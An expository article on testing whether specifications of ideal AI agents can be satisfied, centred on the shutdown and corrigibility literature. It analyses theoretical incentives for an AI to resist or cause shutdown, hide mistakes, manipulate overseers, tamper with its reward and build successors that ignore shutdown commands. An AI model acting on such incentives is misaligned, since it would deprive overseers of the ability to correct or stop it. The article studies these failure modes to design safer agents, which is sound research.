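# Checking that a specification of an ideal AI can be satisfied before reasoning from it

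## What it means for a description of an ideal AI to be satisfiable

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, an ideal agent is a system that exists only as a list of conditions on how it chooses, reasons or responds to people. Theorists write such lists so that they can reason about how very capable AI systems would behave before anyone has built them. The shutdown problem is a well-known case. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out a leading version by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, in which the task is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and is otherwise good at pursuing its goals.

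A specification of an ideal AI is a list of conditions, each called a desideratum. The specification is satisfiable if at least one agent meets every condition, and any such agent is called a witness. Each condition can look sensible by itself even when no agent could meet them all, and a theorist can derive many results from such a list before noticing the problem.

### Agents, policies and preferences

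An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. Its policy, which game theorists call a strategy, is the rule it uses to choose. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) defines a policy as a function from the agent's history of actions and observations to a probability for each possible next action. A policy covers every possible history, including those that never occur.

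A run is one complete history from start to finish. A utility function u assigns a number to each run. Since a policy π makes some runs more probable than others, each policy has an expected utility:

EU(π) = Σ P(r | π) · u(r), summed over all runs r.

An expected-utility maximiser is an agent whose policy has at least as high an expected utility as any other available policy. Wyeth and colleagues trace this standard of rational behaviour to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who derived it from conditions on preferences.

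Preferences can be defined without numbers. X ≽ Y means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y. If X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not, the agent prefers X to Y, written X ≻ Y. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, written X ~ Y, and considers X and Y exactly equally good. If neither holds, the agent does not rank the two, and its preferences have a gap. Preferences are complete when they have no gaps, and transitive when X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z together always imply X ≽ Z.

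To reason from an ideal agent, a theorist usually states the conditions, supposes an agent that meets them, and derives what else must be true of it. In Thornley's work on shutdown, for example, six assumptions about preferences and choice imply that an agent will act to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed whenever it prefers what it expects to happen if the button is not pressed.

### Perron's paradox

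Let N be the largest whole number. If N were greater than 1, then N² would be greater than N, and N would not be the largest. So N is 1.

The algebra is correct, but the argument starts by letting N be the largest whole number, and there is no such number. According to MacTutor's biography *Oskar Perron*, the German mathematician who devised the paradox introduced it while discussing the geometer Jakob Steiner's attempt to prove that the circle encloses the most area of all closed curves of a given length.

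Szekeres (2001), in *The Isoperimetric Problem*, describes Steiner's argument. If a curve has a dent, one can redraw it with the same length and more area. If it has none, one can cut it into two arcs of equal length, keep the arc that encloses more area, and replace the other with its mirror image. Unless the result is a circle, one can then treat four points on it as the joints of a hinged frame and flex the frame to increase the area. Every curve except the circle can therefore be improved, and Steiner concluded that the circle is best. But the construction proves only that if there is a best curve, it is the circle. Szekeres points out that squaring likewise increases every positive whole number except 1, yet 1 is not the largest.

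Steiner's conclusion happened to be true. Szekeres credits Karl Weierstrass with finding and closing the gap after it had gone unnoticed for nearly half a century, although the Mathematical Association of America names Peter Dirichlet among those who saw it. So the same form of argument leads to a true theorem about circles and an absurdity about numbers, and nothing in the argument distinguishes the two cases. The mathematician Laurence Chisholm Young, quoted in Futility Closet's *Perron's Paradox* (2009), called the implications "devastating", because school algebra begins by letting x be the quantity one wants.

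Readers catch Perron's error at once because they already know that 2 is bigger than 1. We usually have no such independent knowledge against which to check a conclusion about an ideal AI. A similar problem in game theory stayed open for decades. In 1993, Kalai and Lehrer showed that players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule learn to predict one another if each assigns positive probability to how the others actually play. Applying this result to players who also choose optimally required a broad class of strategies that includes the best responses to beliefs about that same class. Without one, nobody could say how many interesting players the theorem described. Earlier researchers had found only small classes and proved several impossibility results, according to Wyeth and colleagues, who construct a broad one.

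### Why contradictory conditions imply everything

The claim "every agent that meets these conditions resists shutdown" is false only if some agent meets the conditions and does not resist. If no agent meets the conditions, the claim is true. For the same reason, "every agent that meets these conditions accepts shutdown" is also true. Logicians call such claims vacuously true.

If a list of conditions contradicts itself, any conclusion can be proved from it. Suppose the list implies both that the agent accepts shutdown and that it does not. From "the agent accepts shutdown" it follows that "the agent accepts shutdown or it is harmless", because an "or" statement is true whenever one of its parts is. But the list also implies that the agent does not accept shutdown, so it must be harmless. Replacing "harmless" with "dangerous" gives an equally valid proof that the agent is dangerous. A safety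 guarantee that rests on such a list is therefore no evidence that the agent is safe, even though its proof is formally valid.

A theorist who proved both results would notice the contradiction. In practice, people set out to prove the property they are interested in and stop once they have proved it, so an inconsistent list of requirements can produce many plausible theorems.

### Four outcomes, worked by hand

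Consider an agent with four possible runs. Two of them are short, S0 and S1, and end in an early shutdown. The other two, L0 and L1, are long. In S1 and L1 the agent does its job well, and in S0 and L0 it does it badly. A designer wants an agent that cares about the quality of its work and is unconcerned about how long it runs, and so writes down five conditions:

1. The agent prefers S1 to S0.
2. The agent prefers L1 to L0.
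3. The agent has no preference, in either direction, between any short run and any long run.
4. Its preferences are complete.
5. Its preferences are transitive.

The agent prefers neither S0 nor L0 to the other, and completeness rules out a gap, so it must be indifferent between them (S0 ~ L0). The same reasoning gives L0 ~ S1. It follows that S0 ≽ L0 and L0 ≽ S1, so S0 ≽ S1 by transitivity. But the agent prefers S1 to S0, so S0 ≽ S1 is false, and this contradiction shows that no agent meets all five conditions.

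The same result holds for utility functions, because u would have to satisfy both u(S0) = u(L0) = u(S1) and u(S1) > u(S0), which is impossible. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser, which assigns a number to every run, therefore cannot be what the designer wants.

If we drop completeness, the agent can prefer the good run of each length, ranking S1 above S0 and L1 above L0, and have no preference between runs of different lengths. Transitivity could fail only if some run ranked below one run and above another. Only S0 and L0 rank below another run, and neither ranks above anything, so transitivity holds. All four remaining conditions are met, and these rankings show that those conditions can be satisfied together.

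A designer could keep completeness and give up another requirement instead. An agent that is indifferent between short and long runs, but still prefers S1 to S0 and L1 to L0, has complete preferences that violate transitivity. An agent that ranks all four runs in a single order meets every requirement except the lack of preference between runs of different lengths. Dropping only the preference for S1 over S0 doesn't remove the contradiction, because L0 ~ S0 ~ L1 still implies L0 ~ L1, which conflicts with preferring L1 to L0. The list of requirements therefore has to change, but the designer can choose how.

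Economists and philosophers doubted completeness long before anyone applied it to AI. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) lists Aumann, Bewley and Mandler among those who deny that rationality requires it, and recalls that Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern theory, found it hard to tell indifference from a gap in preferences. The four runs suggest a way to distinguish the two. An agent that is indifferent between S0 and L0 should choose the improved S1 over L0, whereas an agent with a gap may still have no preference.

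The example is a simplified version of a real proposal. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, recommends training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) resolves a similar conflict by dropping a different assumption, the Archimedean property, which rules out infinitely large differences in value. Its robot puts an instruction to shut down ahead of all its other tasks, however valuable they are.

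### Levels of existence

"Such an agent exists" can mean several things. The two rankings exist as a mathematical relation, which is a much weaker sense than existing as a trained system in a data centre. The levels below run from weakest to strongest.

| Level | What it takes | What one may then conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Free of contradiction | Nobody can derive a contradiction from the conditions | The derived results do not come from an inconsistency |
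| True in some mathematical structure | A structure in which every condition holds | The derived results are true of at least one object |
| Realizable | One policy that meets the conditions in every environment | No behaviour of the surroundings rules the agent out |
| Computable | A program that carries out such a policy | The limits of computation do not rule it out |
| Affordable | A program that runs on the time and memory available | Somebody could run a machine with the derived properties |
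| Reachable by training | A training method that produces the agent | The results bear on systems that developers could produce |

A list of conditions can be free of contradiction even though no ordinary agent can meet all of them. For example, a list might require that an agent shut down at some step, but not at step 1, not at step 2, and so on for every number. A proof can use only finitely many of these conditions, and an agent that shuts down late enough meets any finite selection of them, so no proof can derive a contradiction from the list. But no agent whose steps are numbered 1, 2, 3 and onward can meet the whole list. The structures that satisfy it have timelines with extra steps after all the ordinary ones. Anyone who offers a structure as evidence that a description can be satisfied therefore has to check that it is the kind of thing the conditions were about.

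A structure that satisfies the conditions shows that they do not contradict each other. It also exposes faulty derivations, because a statement that is false in the structure cannot follow from the conditions. The two rankings are such a structure, with four elements and two comparisons.

A satisfiable specification may not be realizable, meaning that no policy meets it however the environment behaves. Suppose an assistant must finish every task its user sets and must never act without its overseer's permission. This specification is satisfiable because the assistant can do both if the overseer gives permission, but every policy fails if the overseer never does. Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019), in *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*, analyse the same structure in an arbiter, a controller that shares one resource between two processes.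 Every request must eventually receive a grant, and the arbiter may issue no grant while an outside access signal is off. Both conditions hold in a run where the request, the signal and the grant are on at every step, but no arbiter can meet them if the environment sends one request and then keeps the signal off for ever.

The two ways to repair this are to weaken the guarantee, so that the arbiter doesn't have to issue a grant until the signal comes on, and to assume that the signal comes on infinitely often. The algorithm in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) automates the search for such assumptions by working out how an environment could force a violation and proposing assumptions that exclude that behaviour. A theorem about an arbiter or assistant repaired by adding an assumption holds only where that assumption does.

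In *Realizable and Unrealizable Specifications of Reactive Systems*, Abadi, Lamport and Wolper (1989) describe a game between the system and its environment. A specification is realizable exactly when the system has a winning strategy. Designers often know something about the environment, so Abadi and colleagues also define a weaker notion, in which the designer knows the environment's behaviour exactly. They prove that the two notions agree for all but some artificial specifications. So when an ordinary specification is unrealizable, it fails in some fully predictable environment, even if the designer knows in advance how that environment will behave.

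Realizability is also harder to check than consistency, which may be one reason why people settle for checking consistency. For the finite-state specifications that Abadi and colleagues study, checking consistency takes memory that grows only logarithmically with the size of the specification. Deciding realizability is at least as hard as any problem that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, and their algorithm for it takes exponential time.

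Their definition deliberately lets the system compute functions that no program can compute, so a realizable agent may still be impossible to build. Suppose an agent must approve a successor program exactly when that program will never disable its own off switch. A correct answer exists for every program, so a perfect policy exists as a table of answers. But no program can compute the whole table, because such a program could also solve Alan Turing's halting problem, which is to determine whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Some ideal agents can't be computed exactly but can be approximated. The players that Wyeth and colleagues construct are limit-computable, meaning that an algorithm's successive guesses approach them, with no known bound on the remaining error.

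Many computable agents can't be built in practice because they would need too much computation. A planner that compares every sequence of 100 actions, with ten choices at each step, can be written in a few lines of code, but it would have to examine 10¹⁰⁰ sequences, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Results about this planner can still inform work on real ones, but only with a further argument that the property in question also holds for planners that approximate it.

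The four-outcome agent passes all of these tests easily. It can pick at random among the lengths on offer and then take the better run of that length. This policy works for every selection of runs and needs only a coin toss. Training an agent to follow it is a separate problem. An ordinary reward ranks all runs by giving each a number, so an agent that learns to maximise reward will favour the long run whenever it scores higher. *The Shutdown Problem*, an earlier post by Thornley, proposes lowering the reward for an agent that repeatedly chooses runs of the same length, and *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) develops a reward function for this purpose. Whether training with that function yields the intended agent has to be settled by experiment rather than by reasoning about preference relations.

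A degenerate witness satisfies a specification as written but is useless. Kress-Gazit and Torfah describe an arbiter that grants access to its two processes in turn, whether or not either has requested it. The arbiter never serves both at once and eventually grants every request, so it meets the written conditions. An agent that does nothing likewise leaves its shutdown button alone, and only the requirement of competence excludes it. Wyeth and colleagues set aside a similar case in game theory, in which players start in equilibrium, each certain of the others' strategies, and satisfy the consistency condition without learning anything.

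### Supposing an agent in order to refute it

A theorist can reason about an ideal agent without first showing that such an agent is possible if the aim is to prove that no agent meets a list of conditions. The theorist supposes that one does and derives a contradiction, as in the argument about the four runs. Perron's reasoning becomes a correct proof of this kind if we add that 2 is greater than 1, so 1 is not the largest whole number, and therefore no whole number is the largest.

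Impossibility theorems about AI have this form, and they are sound whether or not the agent they describe could exist. Thornley's six assumptions imply that an agent with a preference for staying on will interfere with its shutdown button. A designer who wants an agent with that preference to leave the button alone can conclude, without building anything, that the agent must violate at least one of the six.

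An impossibility theorem can be true without showing the designer which conditions conflict. If the six assumptions already contradicted one another, the theorem would still be true, but dropping the demand about the button would not remove the contradiction. The theorem locates the conflict precisely when every list made by leaving out one condition has a witness. The five conditions on the four runs narrowly fail this test, because either of the two preferences for good work is enough, with the other three conditions, to cause the contradiction. Without the preference between the long runs, the remaining four conditions pass.

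## How the conditions for an agent that accepts shutdown came into conflict

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, used the word "corrigible" for an AI system that cooperates when its makers try to correct it, even though most goals would give it reasons to resist. They studied shutdown because it is the crudest form of correction and the easiest to model. Their agent maximises the expected value of a utility function U, and they listed five things that U must do:

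1. It gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the shutdown button.
2. It gives the agent no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It gives the agent no incentive to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
4. It gives the agent an incentive to build sub-agents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it makes the agent maximise Uₙ, the designers' first and possibly flawed attempt to write down their own goals.

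The conditions are about incentives because Soares and colleagues did not want an agent that would like to resist shutdown but can't. If the designers only subtracted a penalty for deception, the agent would still gain from misleading them in ways that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover, so it would have a reason to look for them. Soares and colleagues compare this to stopping a toaster from burning bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

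### Setting a reward for shutdown

In the model, the agent takes an action a₁, observes whether someone has pressed the button (and perhaps other things), and then takes a final action a₂. For each a₁, it assigns a probability to every possible observation. It picks the a₂ that maximises U given a₁ and the observation, and it picks the a₁ with the highest expected utility, taking into account how it will then choose a₂.

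The simplest U equals Uₙ if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, U gives the agent a fixed reward c for shutting down and less for anything else. The agent then shuts down after a press, but c is difficult to choose.

Suppose that normal work is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, and that people press it with probability 0.5. The agent could also hide its mistakes, which lowers the probability of a press to 0.1, or misbehave on purpose, which raises it to 0.9. Either manipulation takes some effort, so the agent earns only 9 if nobody presses. Its expected utilities are:

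| Reward c | Work normally | Hide mistakes | Misbehave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

With c = 0 the agent hides its mistakes, and with c = 20 it misbehaves so that people will shut it down. Soares and colleagues prove that both effects are general. If an action would otherwise lower the agent's utility but makes a button press less likely, the agent takes it whenever c is below some threshold (Theorem 1). If such an action makes a press more likely, the agent takes it whenever c is above some threshold (Theorem 2). In this example the thresholds are 7.75 and 10.25. They think too large a reward could be very dangerous, because an agent that can't reach its own button might do serious harm to get somebody else to press it.

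Setting c = 10, the most the agent could earn without a press, avoids both problems here. But the safe range shrinks as manipulation takes less away from the agent's reward. If either manipulation reduces the reward by 0.1 instead of 1, c has to lie between 9.775 and 10.025. A fixed reward is unlikely to stay in such a narrow range, since the value of continuing to operate changes as the agent learns more. For example, that value would rise if the agent won a lottery and fall if it suffered a setback.

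### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's four authors, had proposed a reward that adjusts itself. In the three-step model it looks like this:

U = Uₙ(a₁, o, a₂) if nobody presses the button,

U = Uₛ(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) if somebody does,

where o is the observation, Uₛ is a utility function that rewards shutting down, and

f(a₁) = E[Uₙ | no press; a₁] − E[Uₛ | press; a₁].

The correction f(a₁) gives the agent the utility it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, so the agent gains nothing by preventing a press. It also subtracts the utility the agent expects from shutting down, so the agent gains nothing by causing a press.

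The designer can apply this definition without circularity, even though the expectations in f depend on the agent's final action, that choice depends on U, and U contains f. After a press, f(a₁) adds the same amount to the utility of every final action, so it can't change which of them is best. The designer can therefore work out the final actions first, using Uₛ alone if there is a press and Uₙ alone if there isn't, then use them to calculate f, and then use f to find the best a₁.

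An agent with this utility function shuts down after a press. Before a press, the expected value of U is E[Uₙ | no press; a₁], whether or not anyone will press the button. In the example above, normal work now scores 10 and each manipulation scores 9, regardless of how it changes the probability of a press. More generally, the agent chooses its first action exactly as a maximiser of Uₙ would if it were certain that nobody would press the button. Acting as if nobody will press the button also causes the method to fail.

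Suppose the agent gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The agent can instead build a small arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected value of Uₙ given no press is 10, and the agent builds the arm. The arm doesn't affect the coin, but when it presses the button after tails, the correction term gives the agent the utility it would have expected from heads.

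The agent therefore has an incentive to get the button pressed, which condition 3 rules out. If somebody else had built an arm that pressed the button when a coin landed heads, the agent would want to remove it, which violates condition 2. Soares and colleagues compare this to "managing the news", the philosopher David Lewis's complaint about evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it is evidence for and not only by what it causes. They thought some form of counterfactual reasoning might fix the problem.

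The failure with successors proved harder to fix. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy construction machines. Making the machines obey shutdown commands lowers Uₙ by 0.01. Machines that ignore the commands lower Uₛ by 1,000,000 if somebody presses the button.

| Software | Uₙ if nobody presses | Uₛ after a press | Correction f | U after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys shutdown commands | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
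| Ignores them | 10.01 | −1,000,000 | 1,000,010.01 | 10.01 |

The correction fully compensates the agent for the damage, so the agent saves the 0.01. Theorem 6 in *Corrigibility* shows that it will do so no matter how small the saving or how great the loss. Armstrong's own version of the method avoids this failure, according to Soares and colleagues, but agents that use it still act as if they had false beliefs and so take bad gambles.

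### What the 2015 paper left open

Soares and colleagues reported that they knew of no solution that met all five conditions. They thought it possible that no simple combination of Uₙ and Uₛ of this form could work, and that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation altogether. They did not prove that the five conditions are unsatisfiable, because their theorems cover only a fixed reward and one kind of correction term.

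They did notice a tension between condition 4 (obedient successors) and condition 5 (otherwise maximise Uₙ). Whether these conditions contradict each other depends on what "otherwise" means. If it means the agent must always take the action with the highest Uₙ until somebody presses the button, the agent must write the software that condition 4 forbids, so no agent can meet both conditions. If it means the agent maximises Uₙ only among the actions that keep its successors obedient, the agent gives up 0.01 of Uₙ and meets both conditions in this example.

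The weaker reading raises its own problem of how much effort the agent should put into obedience. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour no matter what might waste resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down. Shutting down also needs a definition. An agent halfway through constructing a building could endanger people nearby if it let go of its machinery at once, but dismantling the building first might take days.

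The list of conditions was too informal for anyone to prove whether an agent could satisfy it, and later work has claimed to do so. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way of modifying any goal so that the agent meets every condition except the one about successors, and an extension that addresses successors as well. Proving that the conditions conflict requires first replacing them with exact ones, and the result then holds for those exact conditions.

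### Indifference and sensible bets

Audere's *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* (2023) does this for part of the list. Let P be an event to which the agent should be indifferent, such as a press of the button, and let U be the goal it should otherwise pursue. The proof assumes that the following hold in every decision problem the agent might face:

- **Sane pure bets.** If two actions make P equally probable, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected U.
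- **Weak indifference.** If one action has a higher expected U than another given that P happens, and also given that it doesn't, the agent prefers that action.
- **No cycles.** The agent's preferences never run in a circle.

In Audere's example, Northland and Southland are at war. The agent can profit by betting on the winner, but it is supposed to be indifferent to who wins. It sends its bet by courier to one of the countries. The courier is eloquent and will try to persuade the local king to surrender, so the country he visits will probably lose. He charges 0.1 for carrying a bet against that country.

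| Courier goes to | Bet on | Payoff if Northland wins | Payoff if Southland wins | Probability that Northland wins | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

If the courier is going to Northland, the agent must prefer a bet on Southland, because it has the higher expected payoff and the choice of bet doesn't affect the war. But sending that bet to Southland saves the fee whoever wins, so weak indifference requires the agent to prefer that. If the courier is going to Southland, a bet on Northland has the higher expected payoff. Sending that bet to Northland saves the fee again, so the agent must prefer the option it first rejected. Audere shows how to construct a similar problem for any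 U that assigns different values to at least two outcomes.

The contradiction depends on all three assumptions, because an agent can satisfy any two of them. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser makes sane pure bets and has no cycles in its preferences. An agent that maximises U on the supposition that P won't happen, like the one with the correction term, satisfies weak indifference and has no cycles. An agent with cyclic preferences can make sane pure bets and satisfy weak indifference.

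A designer has good reason to question weak indifference. Sending the Southland bet to Southland saves 0.1 but cuts the expected payoff from 0.8 to 0.1, because the courier's visit makes Southland likely to lose. Weak indifference compares the payoffs outcome by outcome and ignores how the action affects which outcome happens. Sane pure bets is also open to doubt. A commenter on Audere's post imagines an AI that could release a virus that makes people more intelligent but also unwilling ever to shut the AI down. Careful research that people approve of might carry the same near-zero risk that someone presses the shutdown button, so if the virus brings the benefits sooner, sane pure bets favours releasing it.

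Audere presents the two conditions as consequences of one possible formalisation of the 2015 list, with weak indifference coming from conditions 2 and 3 and sane pure bets from condition 5. The list may therefore still be satisfiable under another reading. The proof also explains why the correction term leads to bad gambles. Since the agent acts as if nobody will press the button, it would accept a bet that creates one paperclip if the button isn't pressed and destroys a million if it is, even when a press is very likely.

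### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley's theorems also apply to agents that don't maximise expected utility. The 2024 journal article *The Shutdown Problem* describes a "shutdown-influencing state", in which an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. These actions change the probability of a press and nothing else that matters later. The First Theorem makes six assumptions:

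- **Option Set Independence.** The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.
- **Backward Induction.** The agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next step and uses this to evaluate its present actions.
- **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.** The agent is indifferent between runs that differ only in what it did about the button in such states.
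- **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries.** Moving probability between prospects that the agent considers equally good makes no difference to it.
- **Transitivity.** The agent's preferences are transitive.
- **Better Chances.** The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y to a lower one.

Under these assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects without a press, and will reliably try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects after one. By Backward Induction, each action amounts to a gamble between these two outcomes. By the indifference assumptions and Transitivity, each outcome is equally good to the agent whichever action led to it, so only the probabilities matter. By Better Chances, the agent then chooses the action that makes its preferred outcome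 more likely.

The proof relies most heavily on Better Chances, but Thornley thinks an agent must satisfy that condition to act even minimally sensibly under uncertainty. Giving up Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation is more natural, and would mean training the agent to dislike tampering with the button.

The First Theorem doesn't create a conflict by itself, because an agent with no preference between the two outcomes can satisfy all six assumptions and leave the button alone. The Second Theorem suggests that a useful agent will rarely be in this position. It applies to agents that satisfy Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. If such an agent has no preference between X and Y, then anything it prefers to one it also prefers to the other, and anything it likes less than one it also likes less than the other.

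Thornley's example is an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one. Among runs of the same length, it prefers more facts to fewer. The six possible short runs and six possible long runs form 36 pairs. For the same reason as in the example with four runs, the agent can lack a preference between any given short run and at most one long run. It therefore lacks a preference in at most 6 pairs and has one in at least 30. The First Theorem implies that the agent has a reason to interfere with the button in each pair where it has a preference.

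The count depends on Completeness. Without it, the agent could have a gap in all 36 pairs, as the agent with four possible outcomes did. Thornley admits that the example is more precise than necessary, since a useful agent only has to generally prefer more facts. The general pattern extends beyond this example, though the exact count of 30 is specific to it.

The Third Theorem bears on whether the losses involved in interfering with the button would usually deter an agent from doing so. It assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness, along with three further conditions. First, a number represents how well the agent achieves its goals at each step. Second, the agent is indifferent between runs that have the same numbers and the same time of shutdown (Pareto Indifference). Third, the agent will accept some earlier loss for a large enough later gain, and turn down some earlier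 gain to avoid a large enough later loss (Patience). Whenever Patience holds for a particular pair of these trades, the agent is willing to accept an earlier loss either to prevent a shutdown or to cause one.

Suppose the agent would rather discover no facts at the first step and 101 at the second than 50 at the first and none at the second. Suppose also that it doesn't care whether it shuts down at once or after one more step with no discoveries. Then it prefers discovering 101 facts at the second step to discovering 50 at the first and then shutting down. It would give up 50 facts to avoid that shutdown, and a more patient agent would give up more.

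Completeness is again the main assumption, because it forces the agent to compare stopping with continuing. Patience determines how much the agent will give up to influence whether the button is pressed. The theorem itself is about preferences between runs, and Thornley says only that it "suggests" a willingness to use resources this way. Thornley examined the assumptions of all three theorems and found none that designers could clearly train a useful agent to violate and whose violation would clearly keep the agent shutdownable. Thornley's later work explores dropping Completeness by studying agents that are neutral about the length of a run.

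### An agent that nobody has asked to shut down

Thorstad accepts Thornley's First Theorem but objects to what people infer from it. A dog that has picked up something disgusting prefers to eat it until its owner tells it to drop it, and then prefers to drop it. Thorstad thinks the theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down, like the dog before its owner speaks.

Thorstad therefore adds an earlier step in which a person may ask the agent to shut down. The request is evidence that continuing might lead to disaster, so an agent that cares about the consequences may now prefer to stop. And an agent that cares about people's wishes may no longer be indifferent to tampering with the button, because tampering would now mean disobeying someone.

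*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* supports part of this. It derives Thornley's impossibility again by assuming that a person's preferences about shutdown are independent of their preferences about the task. Utility is then the sum of a part for shutdown and a part for the task, and the shutdown part favours the same answer whatever the person has said. The impossibility disappears if the preference about shutdown depends on the instruction, although the paper warns that such a preference is hard to learn from data.

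Thornley's article appeared two years before Thorstad's paper, but it supports several replies to that paper. A run in Thornley's article includes everything that has happened so far, so it can include a request. If the request makes the agent prefer shutdown, the First Theorem correctly predicts that the agent will help to cause the shutdown, so Thorstad's agent is not a counterexample.

Thornley also doubts that developers can rely on an agent to care about what people want. Human preferences are complicated, and engineers train agents by trial and error without understanding the results well. An agent trained to dislike tampering might learn only not to block the button, and could still argue people out of pressing it or build a decoy. The dislike might also be too weak to prevent tampering when the agent finds an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goals. Thorstad answers that an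 imperfectly obedient agent need not be so indifferent to people that it would cause a catastrophe after they had urgently told it to stop, and that anyone who expects such indifference needs to argue for it.

Both sides understate how much the order of events matters. In Thorstad's model, the request comes before the agent can do anything about the button. But an agent that prefers to keep running until somebody asks it to stop may have a reason to prevent the request. The First Theorem applies at that earlier point, and Thorstad's own version of the shutdown problem still requires the agent not to prevent requests. The agent would have to care about keeping the button usable before anyone needed it. Whether training produces such agents is an empirical question that requires evidence beyond the theorems.

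Soares and colleagues had also raised a difficulty for agents that treat human objections as evidence. Suppose an agent's designers have told it to maximise people's internal satisfaction, and it is uncertain what satisfies people. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people by switching it off. The agent can use the method its designers gave it to learn what satisfies people, but it has no reason to let them correct that method.

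### A single reward signal

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Aran Nayebi derives a conflict for agents that maximise a single stream of rewards. The proposition makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, which the agent may observe only in part.
- The agent maximises the expected sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1.
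- An action OFF ends the run and yields a reward of 0 for ever after.
- An action REWIRE replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward.
- Some states are catastrophic for people but still give the agent a positive reward.

Nayebi concludes that no single reward function can meet all five conditions from 2015 in every environment of this kind. The agent doesn't choose OFF if continuing is worth more than 0, and it chooses REWIRE whenever it can. For example, with γ = 0.9 and genuine rewards of at most 1, honest work is worth at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, while a tampered reward of 3 per step is worth 30. The agent also passes through a catastrophic state if that is the only route to a very large reward.

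The payoffs assigned to OFF and REWIRE produce most of this result. Shutting down earns a reward of 0, which is the c = 0 case of the three-step model, where the reward was too low. OFF is the agent's own action, and nobody in this environment presses a shutdown button. An agent that declines to switch itself off while it has useful work to do is doing what condition 5 requires, so this part of the proof doesn't show that the agent would stop a person from switching it off. The tampering argument is stronger, because an agent that overwrites its reward has stopped pursuing its task, but it relies on an environment in which tampering earns more reward than any work on the task could.

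Having only one reward signal matters less than the proposition suggests, because the design Nayebi offers to get around the proposition also uses a single number. That number is a weighted total of five scores, in which deference to people has far more weight than the task.

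## Exhibiting a small agent that meets every condition

The most direct way to show that a specification is satisfiable is to write down an agent that satisfies it. This takes five steps:

1. Choose the smallest setting in which every condition has content, so that some agent in that setting would violate it.
2. Describe one agent completely, including what it would do in situations that it never brings about.
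3. Check the conditions one at a time.
4. Ask whether the agent is a degenerate witness. If it is, add a condition that excludes it and look for another agent.
5. List what the setting assumed.

A setting for the shutdown problem needs a button, a way to interfere with it, and a task that the agent can do well or badly. Suppose the agent first leaves the button alone, blocks it or presses it. If the agent leaves it alone, a person presses it half the time. The agent then works well, works badly or shuts down. The specification says that the agent must shut down after a press, work well if there is no press, never block the button and never press it. An agent that leaves the button alone, shuts down after any press and otherwise works well meets all four conditions.

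No agent in this setting can build a successor, so every agent passes the 2015 condition about successors. To test that condition, we would have to add an action such as starting a helper program, with or without an off switch.

The 2015 conditions also cover incentives, so a full witness needs a utility function that makes this behaviour the best available. That is easy in such a small setting, because the function can assign 1 to any run in which the agent behaves as described and 0 to every other run. But this function only lists the right answers, so a designer would have to work them out again for each new task. The more interesting proposals are recipes for turning any task into an agent that accepts shutdown. A recipe has to work in every setting that satisfies the assumptions listed in the fifth step.

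### An agent that always shuts down

An agent that leaves the button alone and then shuts down, whether or not anyone has pressed it, meets three of the four conditions but fails the requirement to work well. If the designer had instead required that the agent never work badly, this agent would have passed, because it does no work.

Doing nothing satisfies most prohibitions, so a specification needs at least one condition that requires useful work. That condition has to apply in situations the agent can't avoid. If the agent had to work well only after someone gave it a task, an agent that shut down before anyone could speak to it would pass.

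### A car factory that accepts correction

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) used a simulated car factory to help develop a recipe. The agent running the factory predicts its world perfectly. At each step it can build ten petrol cars, build ten electric cars, or build nine petrol cars and lobby people to change when they press a button that ends petrol production. Each petrol car is worth 2 to the agent before the press and −2 afterwards. Each electric car is always worth 1. Without lobbying, people press the button after six steps.

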